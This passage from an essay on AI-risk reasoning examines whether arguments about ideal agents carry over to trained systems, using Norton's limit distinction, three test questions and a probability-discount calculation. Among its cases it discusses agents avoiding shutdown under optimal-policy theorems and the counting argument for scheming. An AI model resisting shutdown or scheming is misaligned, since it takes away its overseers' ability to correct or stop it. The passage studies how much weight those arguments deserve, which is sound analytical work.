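To do this, we can use Norton's distinction between a *limit property*, the value that some property of real systems approaches, and a *limit system*, the infinite or perfect system itself. The limit property can differ from the limit system's value, as it does for the ball that is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ball's ratio of surface area to volume is about 2.56 when it is twice as long as it is wide, and 2.37 when it is ten times as long. The limit property is the value this ratio approaches, 3π/4 or about 2.36, but the limit system, an infinite cylinder, has a ratio of 2.

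Extrapolating from measurements of a few ellipsoids would give the right answer for long ones, while studying the infinite cylinder would give an answer that is wrong by about 15%, however long the ellipsoid is.

Sometimes there is no limit system. As a ball grows, its ratio of surface area to volume tends to zero, but no infinite ball has this ratio, because every point of its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre. In other cases the limit system exists but behaves as no finite system can. Norton describes an infinite chain of weights joined by springs, which can start moving without any cause and so violate the conservation of energy. He observes that when infinite and finite systems conflict in this way, physicists change their description of the infinite system to match the finite ones.

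An ideal agent is a limit system, but for safety we need to know a limit property, namely what happens to the behaviour of trained systems as they become more capable. A proof about the ideal agent establishes that property only if the behaviour of trained systems approaches the ideal agent's.

### Three questions for a limit argument

This suggests asking three questions about any limit argument:

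1. Does the property at issue converge as real systems improve, and does it converge to the value that the ideal system has?
2. Does training move systems along the path that the argument assumes?
3. Is the effect large at the distance from the ideal where real systems are?

The second question is necessary because a system can often approach infinity in several ways. The infinite-width limits of neural networks were one example. Simon and colleagues give another, in which theorists make a network infinitely deep and must shrink each layer's contribution. Dividing that contribution by the depth produces a different kind of network than dividing it by the square root of the depth. Large language models built in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

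The order of the limits can matter as well. Take the fraction *n*/(*n* + *m*). If *n* goes to infinity while *m* stays fixed, the fraction tends to 1. If *m* goes to infinity while *n* stays fixed, it tends to 0, and if the two stay equal as they grow, it stays at 1/2. Suppose *n* is an AI system's skill at finding loopholes and *m* is its developers' skill at closing them. Assuming a perfect agent and unchanged supervisors corresponds to taking the first limit. But the developers' skill may grow too, particularly if they use AI systems to help with supervision.

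Singular learning theory illustrates the third question. It gives exact results about an idealised form of learning when the network's size is fixed and the amount of data goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the mathematics but points out that the data needed to guarantee the results may grow exponentially with the number of weights. It also warns against assuming the worst, since many systems behave as their limit predicts long before a proof can guarantee it. The only way to know whether a particular network does is to test the prediction at the size in question.

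Deep learning theorists also have a bridge assumption, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a fine grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They write that nobody has yet made this precise or proved it. They also say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if developers could not get that benefit any other way. Few writers on ideal agents have said as clearly what would refute their own bridge assumptions.

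### The questions applied

For coherence, the property to track is how much an agent loses through inconsistent choices. Larger models contradict themselves less when they state preferences, which is some evidence of convergence. There is little evidence about the path, since larger models may just have learned a more consistent ranking from their training text. The effect may already be large, since the biggest models in that study rarely had cyclical preferences. However, as Shah pointed out, an agent can be perfectly coherent and want nothing dangerous, so an argument from coherence could pass all three tests and still need a separate premise about goals.

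For optimal policies, the property is how often an agent avoids shutdown. In the earlier example with three other end states, the limit system is an ideal agent with an evenly drawn goal, which avoids shutdown 75% of the time. If training instead favours shutdown three times out of four, the clumsy agent in that example avoids shutdown 35% of the time, and an agent that acts optimally 90% of the time avoids it 27.5% of the time. As agents get closer to optimal, the figure tends to 25% and never gets close to 75%, just as the ellipsoid never gets close to the cylinder's ratio.

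So the inference from the shutdown theorem depends mostly on the second question. If training did draw goals evenly, even the clumsy agent would usually avoid shutdown, so the third question would not undermine the inference.

AIXI does worst. Its behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine, so there is no single behaviour for real systems to converge to. A designer could approach AIXI by writing a series of programs that search through more and more possible environments, but training a neural network doesn't produce such a series. Any real program would also remain very far from AIXI, because no computer could try all of the roughly 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, the length of a program of only 125 characters. Arguments that use AIXI's exhaustive search therefore deserve very little weight as predictions. Some arguments mention AIXI only as an example of a capable agent with a goal,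 and these should be judged by the same questions as the arguments from optimal policies.

A literal prediction needs a favourable answer to all three questions. A claim about an attractor doesn't need a favourable answer to the third yet, because it is about where systems will eventually go. A claim about direction depends less on the value the property converges to than on whether the property is moving the right way by a noticeable amount.

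### The arithmetic of a discount

Answers to these questions will usually be uncertain, and we can use probability theory to combine that uncertainty with the argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses the general problem. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's reasoning is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

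The same formula works for limit arguments. Let *r* be the chance that the bridge assumption holds, *p*₁ the probability of some bad outcome if it holds, and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. The overall probability is

*r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from AI. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₀ = 0.10, the result is 0.24 when *r* is 0.2, 0.45 when *r* is 0.5, and 0.66 when *r* is 0.8.

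The difficult part is choosing *r*. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail through an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a mistaken calculation. They use retractions of scientific papers to suggest that at least one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. For a limit argument, one in a thousand would be far too low an estimate. The theorems of deep learning theory were true, and nobody had to retract them. The failures were in the model, specifically in the assumption that real networks were close enough to the ideal ones. A computer-checked proof makes a mistaken calculation almost impossible, but it doesn't reduce this larger doubt about the model.

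We could instead estimate *r* from the record with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for repeated trials. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short run of failures doesn't lead us to conclude that success is impossible. Two successes in six trials give an *r* of 3/8, or 0.375, and an overall probability of 0.36. Four successes in six give an *r* of 0.625 and an overall probability of 0.54.

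### Why the scoring decides the answer

Both of those scores could describe the same events. Of the eight cases from deep learning theory in the earlier table, two concern generalisation bounds, which are not strictly limit arguments. Among the other six, μP is a fairly clear success, and two are failures (the NTK as a guide to better algorithms, and nonparametric rates). The remaining three are partly right: the NTK as a description of trained networks, the instability of large learning rates, and universal approximation. The score depends on how we count these three and the two cases about bounds.

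| Cases counted | Successes | *r* | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six limit arguments, partial successes count as failures | 1 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| The same, but universal approximation counts as a success | 2 of 6 | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all partial successes count | 4 of 6 | 0.625 | 0.54 |
| All eight cases, partial successes count as failures | 1 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| All eight cases, all partial successes count | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
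| Foraging studies, agreement with the predicted optimum | 3 of 26 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The figure can move from 0.24 to 0.54 without anyone disputing an experiment, so a sceptic and a defender could agree on all the facts about neural networks and still report very different discounts.

We can score a partial success by whether that degree of success would be enough for the argument we are judging. The NTK predicted the average accuracy of many fully connected networks well. That counts as a success if the argument needs only a rough average, but not if it depends on what an individual network had learned. The closest cases to arguments about goals are probably the two kinds of bound and the nonparametric rates, because they concern how networks behave on new data. All three failed. Laplace's rule then gives *r* = 1/5 and a probability of 0.24, though with only three cases the imaginary success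 it adds has a large effect.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent and of the same kind. These cases overlap, and people remember them partly because they were surprising. We should therefore treat *r* as a starting point and revise it as better evidence arrives. Suppose *r* starts at 0.375, and an experiment that tests the bridge assumption directly gives a result that is four times as likely if the assumption holds as if it fails. The odds rise from 0.6 to 2.4, *r* rises to 0.71, and the overall probability rises to 0.59. If the result is instead four times as likely when the assumption fails, *r* falls to 0.13 and the overall probability to 0.19. One experiment this informative would change the probability more than most disagreements about how to score the record would.

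### Arguments that share an assumption

People who worry about AI often point out that several arguments lead to the same conclusion. How much this adds depends on whether the arguments can fail separately. Suppose there are three, each with an *r* of 0.375, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability to 0.80. If their bridge assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.625³, or about 0.76, and the overall probability is 0.63. If all three rely on the same assumption, they can't fail separately, so the chance that at least one holds is still 0.375 and the overall probability is still 0.36.

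Ord and colleagues point out that in risk assessments, a second argument reduces the remaining doubt only if it is independent of the first. The shutdown theorem, Krakovna and Kramar's result and the counting argument for scheming all assume that training picks goals more or less evenly from some large set. Someone who doubts this assumption should discount all three together rather than treat them as separate support. Soares's argument from long tasks doesn't rely on counting goals, so it adds more. But like the others, it assumes that trained systems have lasting goals, so it isn't fully independent.

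Showing that training doesn't make all goals equally likely would therefore weaken every argument in the first group, but not those that rely on other assumptions.

### What remains when an argument fails

If we become certain that a bridge assumption is false, *r* falls to zero and the overall probability falls to *p*₀, which is 0.10 in the illustration. We would need evidence of safety to go lower. Similarly, if a forecaster predicts rain and then discovers that she was reading last year's chart, she should return to the base rate for that time of year, say 30%, rather than conclude that the day will be dry.

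The more heavily we discount an argument, the more *p*₀ matters, because it covers every other route to the bad outcome, including trained habits, imitation, misuse and accidents. If incidents like those of 2026 persuaded someone to raise *p*₀ from 0.10 to 0.30, the overall probability would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 with *r* = 0.2, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 with *r* = 0.8. The people who most doubt arguments about ideal agents therefore have the most reason to study how real systems fail.

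The discount also applies to reassuring arguments, where it raises the estimated risk. Suppose the ideal version of the honest predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe would reduce the probability of disaster to 0.01, and *p*₀ is again 0.10. With *r* = 0.375, the overall probability is about 0.07. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one.

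People who disagree about the probability can still agree on a precaution that does little harm compared with the loss it prevents. If a precaution would certainly prevent the loss and does 5% as much harm, it is worth taking whether *r* is 0.2 or 0.8. It is worth taking even if *r* is zero, because a 10% chance of the loss remains.

Much smaller probabilities can matter for catastrophes because the loss is so large. Ord and colleagues observe that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. The first is equivalent to a thousand deaths on average. But a precaution can also fail or cause harm, and someone who recommends one has to estimate those chances too. A precaution with only a one in ten chance of preventing the loss is worth a tenth as much as one certain to prevent it, so a sceptic who puts the risk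 at 10% should give up no more than 1% of what would be lost for it.
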